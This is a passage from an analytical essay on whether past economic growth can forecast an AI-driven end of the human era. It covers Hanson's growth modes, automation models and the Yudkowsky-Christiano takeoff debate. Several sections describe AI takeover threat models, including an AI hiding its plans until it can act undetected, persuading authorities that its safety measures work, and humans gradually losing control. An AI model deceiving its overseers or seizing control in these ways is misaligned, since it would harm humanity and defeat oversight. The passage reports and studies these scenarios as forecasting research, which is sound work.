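Hanson could answer that growth did speed up at the right time if the change from genes to culture happened two million years ago, because his hunting mode begins then. That is possible, but his population estimates also begin then, and for earlier times he measures the size of animal brains, so his figures can't show whether our ancestors' population had been growing more slowly before.

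## From past growth to the end of the human era

Culture began to accumulate hundreds of thousands of years before growth sped up, so nobody could have detected that change of designer from the size of the population. Forecasters who use Hanson's growth modes start from growth instead. They argue that growth has jumped before, so it will probably jump again, and that the next jump will bring the end of the human era.

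Such a forecast could give a date, a size or a kind of event. Hanson's model produces dates, several of which have passed, and sizes, expressed as speed-ups. Vinge's claim is about a kind of event, which output figures alone can't identify. For example, they show that growth was faster in 1900 than in 1700, but not that the cause involved coal and machinery.

A forecast can also depend on a condition. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who sorted predictions about AI into types, give a 1994 forecast by Hanson as an example of a scenario: if people build a human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run, it will cause mass unemployment. That could be true even if such a machine is centuries away. To get from past growth to the end of the human era, we need three premises:

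1. A further growth mode, much faster than industry, is coming.
2. It will come from machines that replace human minds.
3. A growth mode of that kind ends the human era.

The conclusion requires all three premises, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 34% chance.

### The case for another jump

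Hanson defended his method in a June 2008 blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*. He complained that nearly everyone who writes about a future singularity imagines in detail how it might happen and forgets how quickly errors accumulate in such reasoning. A story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only a 35% chance of being right.

Psychologists have good evidence for this bias in everyday planning, and Yudkowsky (2010) retells some of it in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. People who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to complete their essays ten days early but completed them one day early, as they said they usually had in the past. The students would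 have forecast better by using their record instead of their plans.

Hanson uses past sudden jumps in growth as the record for considering the next singularity. He predicted that people would find reasons to treat the next case as an exception, as investors had when they decided that the old rules didn't apply to dot-com companies.

Detailed reasoning about AI has a poor record. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before 2000. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, who founded the field of AI, thought a small group could make a significant advance in one summer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with much less technical knowledge, was more accurate about the decades that followed.

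We can roughly test Hanson's pattern on the past. Suppose an economist in 1700 had known today's estimates of ancient growth, and so knew of one earlier switch, from hunting to farming. That switch made growth about 250 times as fast, so the economist would have expected the next economy to double every three or four years. It eventually doubled about every 15 years. Hunting had lasted 8.9 doublings, so the economist would have expected farming to last 8.9 doublings too. Farming ended 1.3 doublings sooner, an error of about 15% in doublings but 1,200 years in time. This is not bad for such a long-range forecast, and it is a fair reason to take the pattern seriously. But it is a single trial, and Hanson chose the rule after seeing the result.

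### Faster engineers and Moore's law

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that the best forecasting method depends on the problem. Engineers who understand every part of a rocket can calculate its path to the Moon before anyone has flown there. For jobs that people have done many times and tend to be optimistic about, such as writing a textbook, past results are a better guide than plans. But some events are new because the causes at work have changed. For these, he thought the best anyone could do was to picture the causes and, where the evidence was lopsided, draw loose conclusions without numbers.

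His main example was Moore's law. In 2013, Yudkowsky recalled asking Kurzweil about a graph on which the law continued unchanged past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil immediately answered that superintelligent machines would keep the law going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, because faster engineers should make the law run faster, as in Solomonoff's example. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange if it still needed eighteen months to design the next chip.

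In 1976, Robert Lucas made a similar argument, which economists call the Lucas critique. In past data, unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. When the Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect the inflation, and the relationship shifted. It had depended on how people behaved under the previous policy.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay defended the graph by pointing out that computers already did a growing share of the work of designing chips, yet the doubling time had not become shorter, presumably because each generation of chips was harder to design than the last. *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the same point about Intel, whose chips go into the computers that help design its next chips. These examples are good evidence that a feedback loop can exist without causing runaway improvement. But hundreds of people still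 worked on each design, and they didn't get faster, whereas Yudkowsky's argument was about what happens when the people are no longer needed.

The objection is less damaging to Hanson than to Kurzweil. Kurzweil extended one trend past a change in its cause, whereas Hanson expects the industrial trend to break and bases his forecast on the pattern of earlier breaks. Yudkowsky therefore asked why such breaks happen, why they have been similar, and whether the same causes are still at work. Hanson had suggested that a new growth mode needs an economy of a certain size, but he had no explanation for why the speed-ups should be similar. Yudkowsky noted that house prices rose for a long time and then fell, without any deep change in how housing markets work.

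Yudkowsky also expected faster growth if machines did the thinking. He thought Hanson's figures were, if anything, too low. Hanson had modelled an economy that could quickly add workers of human ability, but Yudkowsky thought that faster, larger or better-designed minds would each achieve more than extra copies. Hanson replied that leaving these factors out of a formal model did not mean he thought them negligible. Both men therefore expected growth to speed up, but they disagreed about whether past growth could be used to estimate by how much. Yudkowsky's argument assumes machine minds, so it cannot be used to infer them from growth.

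### Choosing the comparison

Yudkowsky's June 2008 dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* makes fun of arguing from resemblance. In it, Plato reasons that waking follows sleep, so life must follow death. His opponent asks why life is not like a candle, which burns out and stays out. Neither can show which comparison is right, because they never discuss what happens inside a living thing.

Forecasting the singularity has the same problem, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". People have proposed at least four classes of past events to compare it with, and each leads to a different forecast.

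| Past events to compare | Who chose them | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jumps in growth | Hanson | Another jump, to a doubling time of weeks |
| Trends such as Moore's law | Kurzweil | Progress along the same curve |
| Changes in what does the designing | Yudkowsky, if he had to choose | A very large break, of unknown speed |
| Beliefs that a new world is coming | A user of the blog Less Wrong | Nothing, since such beliefs have always failed |

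Yudkowsky himself chose two past events, the origin of life and the origin of human design, and he did not want to extrapolate even from those. He argued that nobody who had watched the universe up to the first self-copying molecule could have predicted squirrels from earlier trends. The total mass of the first replicators would not have helped either, since any mountain weighed more.

*Parsing The Parable*, Hanson's reply to the dialogue, denies that he ever claimed his comparison should override all other reasoning. He thought inside and outside views were usually about equally valuable. He accepted that uncertainty makes it harder to choose the right past cases, but pointed out that it also makes causal reasoning harder, because the forecaster has to decide which causes matter and how strong they are. This is a good answer to anyone who treats causal reasoning as the safe alternative.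 Yudkowsky conceded in 2013 that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, but he still thought that anyone who named the next doubling time was claiming to know too much.

Hanson also objected to calling his comparison superficial. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he argued that no feature is deep or shallow in itself, since its importance depends on the question. A hammer's length and the mass of its head matter if we want to know how hard it hits, but its texture and colour matter if we want to hang it on a wall. He preferred economists' concepts because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky answered that grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the word "singularity" very nearly assumed the conclusion. Years later, in *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson's main criticism of discussions of AI risk was still that they used untested concepts.

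Economists tested their concepts on economies in which people did the thinking, but the forecast is about an economy in which machines do it. Yudkowsky sensibly suggested that past cases are a reliable guide when the new case differs from them no more than they differ from one another. Farmers and factory workers shared the same species, the same kind of brain and the same number of years to grow up. A machine workforce would differ in all three ways, so by this rule we should trust the pattern much less for the next switch than for the last one.

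Even one person's outside views can conflict. Hanson's growth pattern implied that a switch was already overdue or would come in the later part of this century. He expected AI to cause that switch, yet in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he put human-level AI at least a century away, and perhaps several. That second estimate looks doubtful now that AI systems "are starting to build themselves" (Reed 2026, *The Goodhart Singularity*).

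Hanson was less sure of the pattern than his critics sometimes imply. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it failed, he gave a 25% to 50% chance that it would not continue roughly as before, which leaves a 50% to 75% chance that it would. His preferred model has failed since 2000, so even 50% seems too high if "roughly as before" includes a doubling time in weeks. A smaller speed-up is considerably more likely.

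### Why machines would have to do the work

Hanson looked for the cause of the next switch by elimination. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction are each only a small percentage of a rich economy, so an improvement in only one of them can't transform the whole economy. Even molecular nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than a tenth of American output.

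Suppose a sector accounts for 5% of all spending, and everything it sells becomes free. People can then buy what they bought before with 95% of their money, so total output can rise by about 5%. At recent growth rates, the world economy grows that much in a year and a half. But wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and Hanson attributed much of the rest to labour indirectly, since company profits largely reflect entrepreneurs' earlier efforts. He concluded that only replacing or dramatically improving human labour would be a big enough change.

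The argument would have failed in 1760. Cotton then made up well under 1% of British national income, and most people in the world worked on the land. An economist who looked for the largest cost would have expected the next growth mode to come from farming and dismissed spinning machines and steam engines because their industries were tiny. Those industries mattered because they grew and other industries adopted their methods. Elimination therefore rules out only inventions that stay within one sector, and it may be hard to tell in advance which ones will.

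A better argument that machines would cause the next growth mode depends on how fast that mode is. If output doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. It takes around twenty years to raise and train a new worker, and existing workers could hardly become thousands of times as productive every year while remaining essential to production. Machines would therefore have to do most of the thinking. But if output doubled every five years, the cause might be something else, such as drugs or genetic changes that made people smarter.

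Hanson estimated that if machine workers could be made as quickly as employers needed them, the growth rate could double or quadruple. Quadrupling today's 3.5% gives 14%, at which the economy would double in about five years. That is still slower than the growth he describes, and his article relies on two further effects to reach it. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so a workforce of computers would keep getting cheaper. Faster growth would also increase the use of computers and spending on their design, so they would improve more quickly.

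Hanson had to explain why machines have replaced workers for centuries without such an explosion. He pictured all tasks as a landscape, with the jobs people do best on high ground and the jobs machines do best under the sea. As machines improve, the water rises. People lose the tasks it covers, but their remaining tasks can become more valuable. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the pay of saddle makers and stable hands and raised the pay of machinists and car designers. So far the gains have usually been larger than the losses. That could change suddenly if the water reached a wide plateau, where a small rise would cover a huge number of jobs.

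He expected a plateau because he thought the first machines able to do most human work would be whole-brain emulations, computer copies of particular people's brains. An emulation would be about as good as a person at almost everything, so machines would take over most jobs at about the same time. But as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes, machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Systems trained this way are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, which suggests that they will take over jobs in stages. This weakens Hanson's reason for expecting human labour to be replaced suddenly, though it doesn't make the replacement any less likely.

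The second premise is probably true if the next mode is as fast as Hanson expects, and uncertain otherwise. Its support comes from wages, computers and the time it takes to raise a child. The earlier switches to farming and industry hardly support it, because neither began with a replacement for the human mind.

### People in a machine economy

Hanson thought that after the switch, humans would be neither all-powerful nor hunted. A few human jobs might survive and even pay better, since some rich people might want real humans to serve and entertain them. But if machines took every task, most people could not live on their wages. In either case, most of the world's income would no longer come from labour.

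People would live on capital instead. Anyone who owned land, or a business that built or supplied machines, would see that wealth grow about as fast as the economy, and Hanson thought that a small part of it would be enough to live on comfortably. Shares worth $1,000 that doubled every month would be worth about $4 million after a year. Someone with nothing would still have nothing, and the poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2% of its wealth. Humans as a group would be comfortable in Hanson's scenario, but billions of them would depend on gifts, taxes or a previously arranged share in the machines.

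He concedes more about the loss of human control than his article's cheerful tone suggests. Fast machine minds would hold key positions of authority, and slow human committees and regulators would become marginal. Machines would do much of the administrative and legal work. Humans would keep their property but depend on others to enforce their claim to it.

He argued that the machines would respect that claim for the same reason that tall people do not fear being killed by short people, or left-handed people by the right-handed: they trade, make friends and marry across the difference. Wars, he said, happen between groups that live largely apart, so machines that were well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone. But left-handed people do as much useful work as everybody else. Pensioners are a closer comparison, because they consume without working and nobody attacks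 them for it. Workers, however, have a reason to protect pensioners that machines would not have to protect humans, since workers expect to become pensioners themselves.

The machines' speed would make the arrangement more fragile. If they thought a thousand times as fast as people, a thirty-year retirement would last 30,000 years for them. No human legal system has protected anyone's property for even a tenth of that time.

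Whether humans would remain the most capable depends on whether we count emulations, which would be copies of human minds. Hanson expected them to fall in love, gossip, commit crimes and make art. They would also be very poor, earning just enough to rent a tiny body and some power. If they are people, then most people would be machines, and the human era would continue in a different form. If they are not people, or if the machines are trained systems that aren't copies of anyone, humans would probably no longer be the most capable.

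The two sides can therefore disagree about whether the same future is a disaster. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* put Hanson's probability of doom from AI below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 99%, but added that many people, including Yudkowsky, would count Hanson's hopeful outcome as doom. Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about facts. In 2008, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

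### What happened to foragers and farmers

If past switches are a guide to the speed of the next one, they should also be a guide to what happens to people who lived by the old mode. Hanson used them this way. He argued that the first to adopt a new mode had gained a smaller advantage over everyone else with each switch, and he expected only moderate inequality from the next one.

The best evidence about the first foragers to meet farmers comes from ancient DNA. Geneticists found that farming spread through Europe mostly with migrants, and not as an idea that local people took up, which archaeologists had long disagreed about. The first farmers in central Europe got more than nine-tenths of their ancestry from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, and very little from local foragers. Farmers reached Britain about 6,000 years ago, and the foragers' ancestry almost disappeared there within a few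 centuries.

The foragers survived in some places. In parts of Germany and Spain, their share of the farmers' ancestry later rose to roughly a fifth, so the two groups must have had children together. Bones from one German cave show that some people there still lived largely on freshwater fish about 2,000 years after farmers settled the region. In central Anatolia, where farming was established much earlier, the first farmers descended mainly from local foragers. What happened to foragers seems to have depended on whether they took up farming themselves or met people who already farmed.

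DNA can show whose descendants survived, but not how the others died out. Suppose a region has equal numbers of foragers and farmers, the number of foragers stays the same, and the farmers double every 909 years, as in Hanson's model. After 4,000 years, foragers would be less than 5% of the population, even if nobody had killed them. Such growth can't explain Britain, because in 400 years it would increase the number of farmers by only about a third. Large-scale migration must have played a part, and disease or violence may have too.

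Such a replacement can also happen without a new growth mode. About 4,500 years ago, newcomers partly descended from herders of the eastern steppe replaced around nine-tenths of the ancestry of Britain's farmers, again within a few hundred years. Hanson's figures show no change of growth mode at that time.

Farmers fared much better when industry came, at least in the countries that industrialised. About four in ten American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than one in fifty do now. But the farmers' children found work in factories, shops and offices. Worldwide, about a quarter of workers still farm. In countries that industrialised later, most farmers survived but many lost control of their affairs, as in India, which Britain ruled until 1947. Foragers who met people from an industrialising country often suffered worst of all. Several thousand people lived in Tasmania when British settlers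 arrived in 1803. By 1847, after disease, killings and forced removal, only 47 remained at the government's settlement, though others survived elsewhere and have descendants today.

| Population | Could they still earn a living? | Did they keep control? | Did they survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European foragers when farmers came | Some, for up to 2,000 years | Mostly not | In part, through mixed descendants |
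| Farmers in industrialising countries | Yes, in new jobs | Largely | Yes |
| Farmers in colonised countries | Mostly | No, often for generations | Mostly |
| Humans in Hanson's scenario | Few, by working | Partly, as owners | Yes |

The comparison between foragers and farmers supports Hanson's view that switches have become less deadly for those left behind. He gave three possible reasons. First, people who can share information can copy a new method, so its inventors have less need to displace them. Second, people who depend on one another find it harder to push each other aside, which is why Britain gained little over the rest of western Europe from starting the Industrial Revolution, while western Europe gained a great deal over everyone else. Third, each doubling of the economy now spans fewer generations, so the first movers have less time to multiply. With 25-year generations, a doubling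 took about 9,000 generations under hunting and 36 under farming, and takes less than one under industry.

Hanson admitted that the last reason depends on how long a generation is, and machines could reverse it. A machine that copied itself every hour would go through 720 generations in a month. Information sharing is also a weaker reason when the change comes from machines. A forager could learn to farm, and a farmer's daughter could learn to run a loom, but no human can learn to think a thousand times faster or copy herself.

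The main difference between industrialisation and AI, as a commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* noted, is that people whom industry put out of work could move elsewhere in the economy, whereas AI could take most of the economy out of human hands. Horses are perhaps a better precedent for labour that nobody needs any more. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, humans own property, vote and can make laws before the change comes. Hanson's hopeful outcome rests on these advantages, which do not depend on the pattern in the growth figures.

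### How much of the inference survives

The growth record gives some weak support to the first premise, that growth may speed up again, and very little to the other two. Most of the case for machines does not depend on estimates of world product before 1900. Brian Holtz, who called himself more of a singularity sceptic than Hanson, suspected that Hanson had turned to the historical pattern because his analysis of brain emulations needed additional support. The pattern does provide a little, since it shows that very large changes in growth are possible.

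Whether fast growth would end the human era depends on which ending we mean. If machines made the economy double every few weeks, human labour would almost certainly lose most of its economic importance, as Hanson accepts. Humans would probably also stop being the most capable beings, unless we count their copies as human. Loss of control is a serious possibility, and it has happened before, to colonised farmers and to Europe's foragers. Extinction does not follow from fast growth, and would need a separate argument about the machines' goals and who could stop them. The blog reader was therefore right that we cannot predict the event Vinge described from GDP, although growth at Hanson's speeds would be strong evidence that people had stopped doing most of the work.

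## Whether the end of the human era would show in GDP

If the economy grew at Hanson's speeds, we could conclude that machines did most of the work. But the human era could also end while measured growth stayed ordinary, because humans might lose control before growth changed, or the statistics might leave out much of what machines produced. Machine labour would affect growth most directly, so we start with it.

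### Growth with machine workers

A standard formula for output is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α),

where K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment), L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α is about a third. If K doubles while L stays the same, output rises by only 26%, because there are too few people to use the new machines. If both double, output doubles. People take about twenty years to raise, so L grows slowly however rich the economy becomes.

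Now suppose machines can do all the work. Firms can then build workers in the same way as they build trucks, and L grows in step with K. Output becomes proportional to capital, Y = BK, where B is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines. If the economy invests a share s of its output, and a share d of its machines wears out each year, output grows at the rate

g = sB − d.

Suppose that $3 worth of machines produces $1 of output a year, that the economy invests a quarter of its output, and that 5% of the machines wear out each year. Growth is then 3.3% a year, about the same as today, so in this example full automation does not speed up growth by itself. It does change the effect of better technology. With human workers, doubling A eventually raises output a little under threefold, after which growth returns to its old rate. With machine workers, doubling B raises the growth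 rate itself, from 3.3% to 11.7%. If B improved by 10% a year, growth would pass 50% a year after two decades.

In 2001 Hanson put machine workers into a standard growth model. At first they took only the jobs where they had the largest advantage over people, and later most of the others. With fairly cautious assumptions, growth rose from 4.3% a year to around 40%, roughly the rate at which computers were improving. Growth could accelerate further if the machines also did research, since a larger economy would again mean more inventors.

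The formula leaves out land, energy and raw materials, and it assumes that machines can do everything. Economists who doubt the explosion mostly question one of these two simplifications.

### Hanson's and More's objections in 1998

Hanson was more sceptical in his 1998 comment on Vinge's idea. He argued that faster thinking would bring only a one-time jump in world product. If engineers finish their calculations in half the time, some goods become cheaper, but output need not grow any faster in later years. He noted that average IQ scores had risen greatly over the previous century, but at a steady rate. This is a good objection when applied to a single improvement in thinking speed, which works like the doubling of A above, but it is much weaker against machine workers that multiply and keep improving.

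Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, also worked out what a technology would have to do to cause explosive growth. In a slightly simplified form, his model has three equations:

r = p + g
r = iR
g + n = sR

In the first, r is the return that investors require. It equals their impatience, p, plus the growth of consumption per person, g, because people who expect to be richer later need more persuading to save. In the second, R is the total return on the least attractive project that anyone undertakes, and investors keep only a share i of it because other people copy their ideas. In the third, total growth, which includes population growth n, depends on R and on the share of capital, s, that goes into making more capital. Combining the three gives

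total growth = s(p − n) / (i − s).

Hanson put p at 3%, n at 1.4% and i, "somewhat arbitrarily", at 50%. (He labels the result growth per person, but it matches his figures for total growth.) Growth shoots up as s approaches i.

| Share of capital invested | Return needed on the worst project | Total growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 34% (1995) | 10% | 3.4% |
| 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 49% | 160% | 78% |

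The middle column shows the obstacle to faster growth. A technology that makes a few projects very profitable does little for growth, because rivals use up the extra profit racing to be first. To raise growth much, it has to improve even the worst project that anyone in the world still thinks worth doing. Most projects also need many things at once, such as land, energy, trained staff and official permission. Hanson thought even free electricity would have only a minor effect at first, because consumers pay mostly for its delivery.

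He doubted that any single technology could meet these conditions quickly, but thought that all new technologies together might do so by about 2150, which is later than most of the dates he got from growth modes. Machine labour probably comes closer to meeting his conditions than any other invention, since nearly every project uses labour.

Max More expected a surge instead of a singularity because he thought the rest of the world would slow a superintelligence down. It would need money and the cooperation of other people, companies and machines, so it would mostly have to work at their speed. It would also have to wait for the results of experiments. He wrote that companies had used computers for decades before they reorganised their work enough to improve productivity noticeably. He concluded that superintelligence might appear suddenly but change the world gradually.

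More made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology, where physical changes could be quick. His argument is therefore strongest for the first years of machine labour. If machines could eventually build factories and run companies themselves, they would depend less on the slow partners he described. Courts, voters and regulators would still cause delays, but only while machines had to wait for their decisions.

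### The last tasks to automate

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies to the whole economy as well as to chip design. Suppose all goods require a fixed mix of tasks, and machines take over another tenth of the tasks each year and do them at no cost. The people they replace move to the remaining tasks.

| Tasks automated | Output compared with the start | Growth during that year |
|---|---|---|
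| 10% | 1.1 times | 11% |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 14% |
| 50% | 2 times | 20% |
| 70% | 3.3 times | 33% |
| 90% | 10 times | 100% |
| 100% | No limit from labour | – |

Automating the first half of the tasks only doubles output, while automating the last tenth removes the limit. In *The Great Inflection?*, Clancy and Besiroglu debated the effects of AI that could do "most or all" of the tasks people do. The difference between most and all would be enormous in an economy like this one. The limits would be looser in practice, because real goods don't need an exactly fixed mix of tasks.

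Economists also disagree about how quickly machine researchers would improve technology. On a podcast by the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho discussed the economist Charles Jones's model, which most of this work relies on. In that model, a shortage of researchers holds technology back. Over the last century, research effort has had to grow about three times as fast as productivity. If the number of machine researchers doubled every year and the same ratio held, productivity would grow by about 26% a year.

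Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, thinks the ratio would not hold for a very sudden increase. No matter how many engineers a company sends to improve an assembly line, they can achieve only so much in five minutes. But some of that limit comes from the difficulty of dividing a project among separate minds, which a larger artificial mind might not need to do. The Jones model could therefore be wrong in either direction. It also leaves out the need for profit. If each new AI model loses its customers to a better one within months, investors may stop paying for the next.

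Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model calculates output largely from the share of tasks that AI has automated. It assumes that some amount of computing power would be enough to automate everything, then estimates how many tasks smaller amounts could automate. Trammell called these intermediate estimates "totally made up". Anson Ho of Epoch AI largely agreed and asked what anyone could use instead. Such a model shows how automation and growth might be connected, but it is poor evidence of when growth would rise.

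Trammell took another objection from Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI. Mishkin had to explain something to him in an email and then discuss it on a video call. An AI could have written the email, but she would then have had to learn its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself. A model that counts tasks would treat half of this job as automated, even though AI had saved no time. If much work is like this, growth will rise later and more suddenly than task counts suggest, once machines can do the whole job.

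Despite these doubts, Trammell thinks growth will more likely than not reach about ten times its present rate within fifty years. At 30% a year, the economy would become about 700 times as large in 25 years. He puts the odds of growth far above 30% at about even. The economists who object therefore mostly dispute the timing and upper limits of faster growth, and few of them give a reason why growth would stay at 3% once machines could do everything.

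### Would growth rise before superintelligence?

Any rise in growth from machine labour would serve as a warning only if it came early enough. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano expected a "slow takeoff", which he defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. He argued that weaker AI systems would already have transformed the world before anyone built the most powerful ones.

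Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be very fast. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still have no major effect on the economy until shortly before it dominated. In a reply to the post, Christiano gave a simple calculation that assumed AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output grows 3% a year, and counts from the year in which AI output equals human output.

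| Year | Human output | AI output | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 89 | 1 | 4% |
| −3 | 92 | 4 | 6% |
| −2 | 94 | 11 | 11% |
| −1 | 97 | 33 | 24% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 53% |
| 1 | 103 | 300 | 102% |

Output more than doubles in the four years to year 0 and then doubles again in the next year, which just meets Christiano's definition. The growth rate would still have given little warning, because it was only 4% four years before AI caught up with people. If AI output grew fivefold each year instead, total output would have risen by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling. With these assumptions, the definition is met only if AI output multiplies by less than about 3.2 each year.

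Christiano gave reasons why the real transition might be slower than this sum. People and AI would complement each other for a while instead of simply competing, new computers would take time to build, and investment could not keep rising so fast. But the transition could also be faster, because most AI systems might work on improving AI, which only a small minority of people do. They could then speed up AI research long before they matched the output of the whole human workforce. In the reply, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from an earlier 30% to 40–50%. Most of that was for cases close to his dividing line, and he gave less than 10% to a truly sudden jump.

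Christiano's confidence in a gradual change came partly from history. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he lists how long each doubling of world output took from the year 0 onwards, starting with 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years. Each took at least a third as long as the one before. A jump from doublings of about 20 years to a one-year doubling would break this pattern. But the list starts after farming had spread. On Hanson's fitted curve for the switch to farming, output doubled in 2,000 years after growing by only about 8% in the previous 8,000. If that curve is right, at least one past takeoff was fast by Christiano's standard.

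### Yudkowsky's sudden end

In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", without passing through 30% on its way to 3,000%. (Christiano pointed out that world growth was 3–4%.) Yudkowsky was thinking of a superintelligence that kills everyone with technology that people do not have. There would be no years of high growth beforehand, and nobody would be left to measure output afterwards.

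Yudkowsky gave two kinds of reason, the first of which explains why growth would stay low. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, but then spend years getting permission to sell it. Rules also limit housebuilding and the movement of workers between countries. A moderately clever AI would meet the same barriers, so many of its inventions would never reach the market. An AI able to overcome those barriers would already be dangerous. Yudkowsky thought the company that ended the world might also have the technology for a true self-driving car, which regulators would have approved a few years later had the world survived.

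The second kind of reason explains why the end would be sudden. In a nuclear reactor, a small change in how many new neutrons each neutron produces can turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. An AI's behaviour could also change abruptly, because an AI that could hide most but not all of its plans would have reason to wait, and might act as soon as it could hide them all.

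Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies try to make every version of their AI useful, so they would find and sell the weaker forms of any powerful ability first. If one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier system could probably have done it in a month, and would have done it first. He also doubted that rules would block growth everywhere. Factories, solar panels, robots, mines and computer chips all offer room for improvement, and it would be strange if every country refused to build them.

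Christiano has the better case on regulation, because one large country that allowed machine-built factories could raise world growth noticeably. But the case for a sudden end does not depend on regulation, since a machine might cross an important threshold in a laboratory as easily during a boom as during ordinary growth. Yudkowsky conceded that the first such machine might come from an industry already earning huge profits, but he thought everyone would still die.

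The two men looked for a bet that would settle the matter. Christiano proposed betting that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of Christiano's forecast. They could not find a comparable sign for Yudkowsky's forecast, because it allows almost any growth rate before the end. He could win only through a catastrophe that left nobody to pay him. His view is therefore hard to test, but it could still be true.

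### Losing control first

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that GDP is the wrong thing to watch even if nobody dies suddenly. He was concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe. Better AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but probably through different abilities and after different delays, so either could come first.

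He described many ways humans could lose control before economic growth sped up. Speeding up the world economy means replacing millions of workers, which requires AI that costs less than they do. A political faction might need only one brilliant AI adviser, even at a million dollars a day. New products need factories and customers, which take time, but conquest can be fast. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. Governments might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it. An AI might not have to defeat anyone if it could persuade the authorities that its safety measures worked and that the critics were paranoid.

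Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European expansion. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. World output was still close to its earlier trend, and its growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. Someone in Mexico or Java who waited for a jump in world output would have noticed the loss of control more than a century late.

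This precedent shows clearly that power can change hands without a change in growth, but it is weaker evidence about which would come first with AI. The conquerors' power came from ships, guns, local allies and epidemics, while later growth came largely from coal and machinery. With AI, the same systems might provide both the power and the growth. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the comparison, and reported that Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, partly because new AI products would reach the market much sooner than older inventions had.

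People might also lose control slowly, without an attack or a secret plan, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, competition pushes companies and governments to use it, which gives them less reason to respond to what people want. Losing control in one area then makes losing it in another more likely, for example when companies that employ hardly anyone use their wealth to influence the law.

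GDP would be a misleading guide to the end of the human era because it would be rising. Suppose output grows by 10% a year for twenty years, while the share of spending that people direct falls from 100% to 20%. The rest is spending by AI-run companies buying equipment from one another. Output is then 6.7 times as large, and people can spend about a third more than before. By the usual measures people are better off, even though they now direct only a fifth of the economy's output.

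In the early stages, people would still have votes and property, and could use them to protect their position. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, so a government that doesn't rely on its citizens for income does not always stop listening to them. But Norway's democratic institutions were well established before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to run the country. The danger Kulveit and colleagues describe is plausible, but how likely it is depends on whether people act while organisations still need them.

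### What GDP leaves out

Even if machines did transform production, the growth figures might not show it clearly. Trammell and Ho discussed an imaginary economy whose only product is horses. Its people would rather have ten horses than five, but no number of horses would give them the life of a middle-class American today. A statistician who measured output by counting horses would record unlimited growth as the herd multiplied. The horse economy could overtake the modern one in measured output without ever providing anything as good. The same flaw in measurement can make growth look too small when the main improvement is in new kinds of goods.

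Statisticians calculate real growth roughly as an average, in which each good counts according to its share of spending:

growth = (share of good 1 × its growth) + (share of good 2 × its growth) + …

A new good has a tiny share of spending at first because it is expensive and few people buy it. Its share rises as it gets cheaper and more people want it, then falls once everyone has enough, as has happened with food in rich countries. If a good made up a thousandth of spending and its output grew tenfold in a year, it would add only 0.9 percentage points to GDP growth.

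Trammell used this to show that growth figures could stay moderate even after full automation. Machines might make goods almost free, one after another. Each would then drop out of the average, while people spent most of their money on newer goods that were still hard to make. He thought it reasonable to imagine a period when the world looked remarkably different and measured growth was not very high, though he did not expect this effect to hold growth near its present rate forever.

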